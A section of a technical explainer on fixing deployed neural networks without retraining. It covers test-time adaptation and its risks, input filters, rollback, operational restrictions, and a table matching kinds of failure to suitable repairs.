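### Measures that need no retraining

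Test-time adaptation adjusts a network to new data as it runs, without labels. The simplest form changes only the means and standard deviations that many networks use to normalise their signals. Suppose a signal had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, but fog reduces these to 6 and 1. A value of 7 is fairly high in fog. Normalising it with the training figures gives −1.5, as if it were low, while using figures recalculated from recent images gives +1.

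The recalculation relies on recent images containing a normal mixture of classes. If a camera records only lorries for an hour, the program may remove the signals that distinguish lorries from cars. Very small batches give unreliable averages, and batches that mix fog with bright sunshine give averages that suit neither. An attacker who supplies some of the images in a batch can also influence the answers for the others.

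More ambitious forms also change a few weights to make the network's predictions more confident, by reducing the entropy $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$. This is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1, even if it confidently gives the same wrong answer to every image. Errors can therefore reinforce themselves until the network collapses. Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting the changes, checking the network regularly on labelled images and keeping the original settings ready. Because the network keeps changing, a test before release no longer exactly describes the network in use.

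Engineers can deploy an input filter sooner than a retrained network, and they can train the filter from a few observed attacks. Like the PatchNAS gate, however, it has to recognise failures without knowing the correct answer. A filter that flags low-confidence predictions would have let through the squirrel that SqueezeNet labelled a sea lion with 99% confidence. If the filter sends inputs to a person, someone has to be available, and that person can make mistakes, as the remote worker did in the Waymo incident.

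When an update causes a failure, rolling back to the previous version is often the best emergency measure. For instance, restoring the software Waymo used before its August 2025 release might have removed the school-bus fault while engineers prepared the fix. Rolling back doesn't help with a weakness that all earlier versions share, such as KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups of stones.

A company can also restrict where or when the system operates, as the Austin school district asked Waymo to do. A restriction needs no training data and works even before anyone understands the cause of the failure. However, the company has to offer less service, and the restriction works only if something other than the failing network, such as a clock, a map or a separate fog sensor, can recognise the dangerous conditions.

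The following table matches failures to repairs. It is a rough guide, since few experiments have compared these repairs on the same failure.

| Failure | Available data | Time to act | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors in recognisable conditions | incident reports | minutes to hours | restrict operation, then find the cause |
| New errors caused by an update | a safe earlier version | minutes to hours | roll back, then correct the update |
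| An attack already in use | a few examples | hours | filter inputs, then adversarial training |
| One kind of image damage | about 100 failures and some original images | hours | a patch with a gate, tested on clean images |
| One kind of image damage | 1,000 or more failures and the original data | days | fine-tuning with AugMix or DeepRepair |
| A gradual change in all images | many unlabelled images of mixed classes | hours | cautious test-time adaptation |
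| A few inputs that must be right | those inputs with labels, and a small network | minutes to hours | provable repair |
| A new lasting obstacle for a controller | a model of the machine and a valid certificate | seconds to minutes | local certificate repair |
| Many unrelated errors | thousands of new labelled examples and the original data | days to weeks | retraining the whole network |
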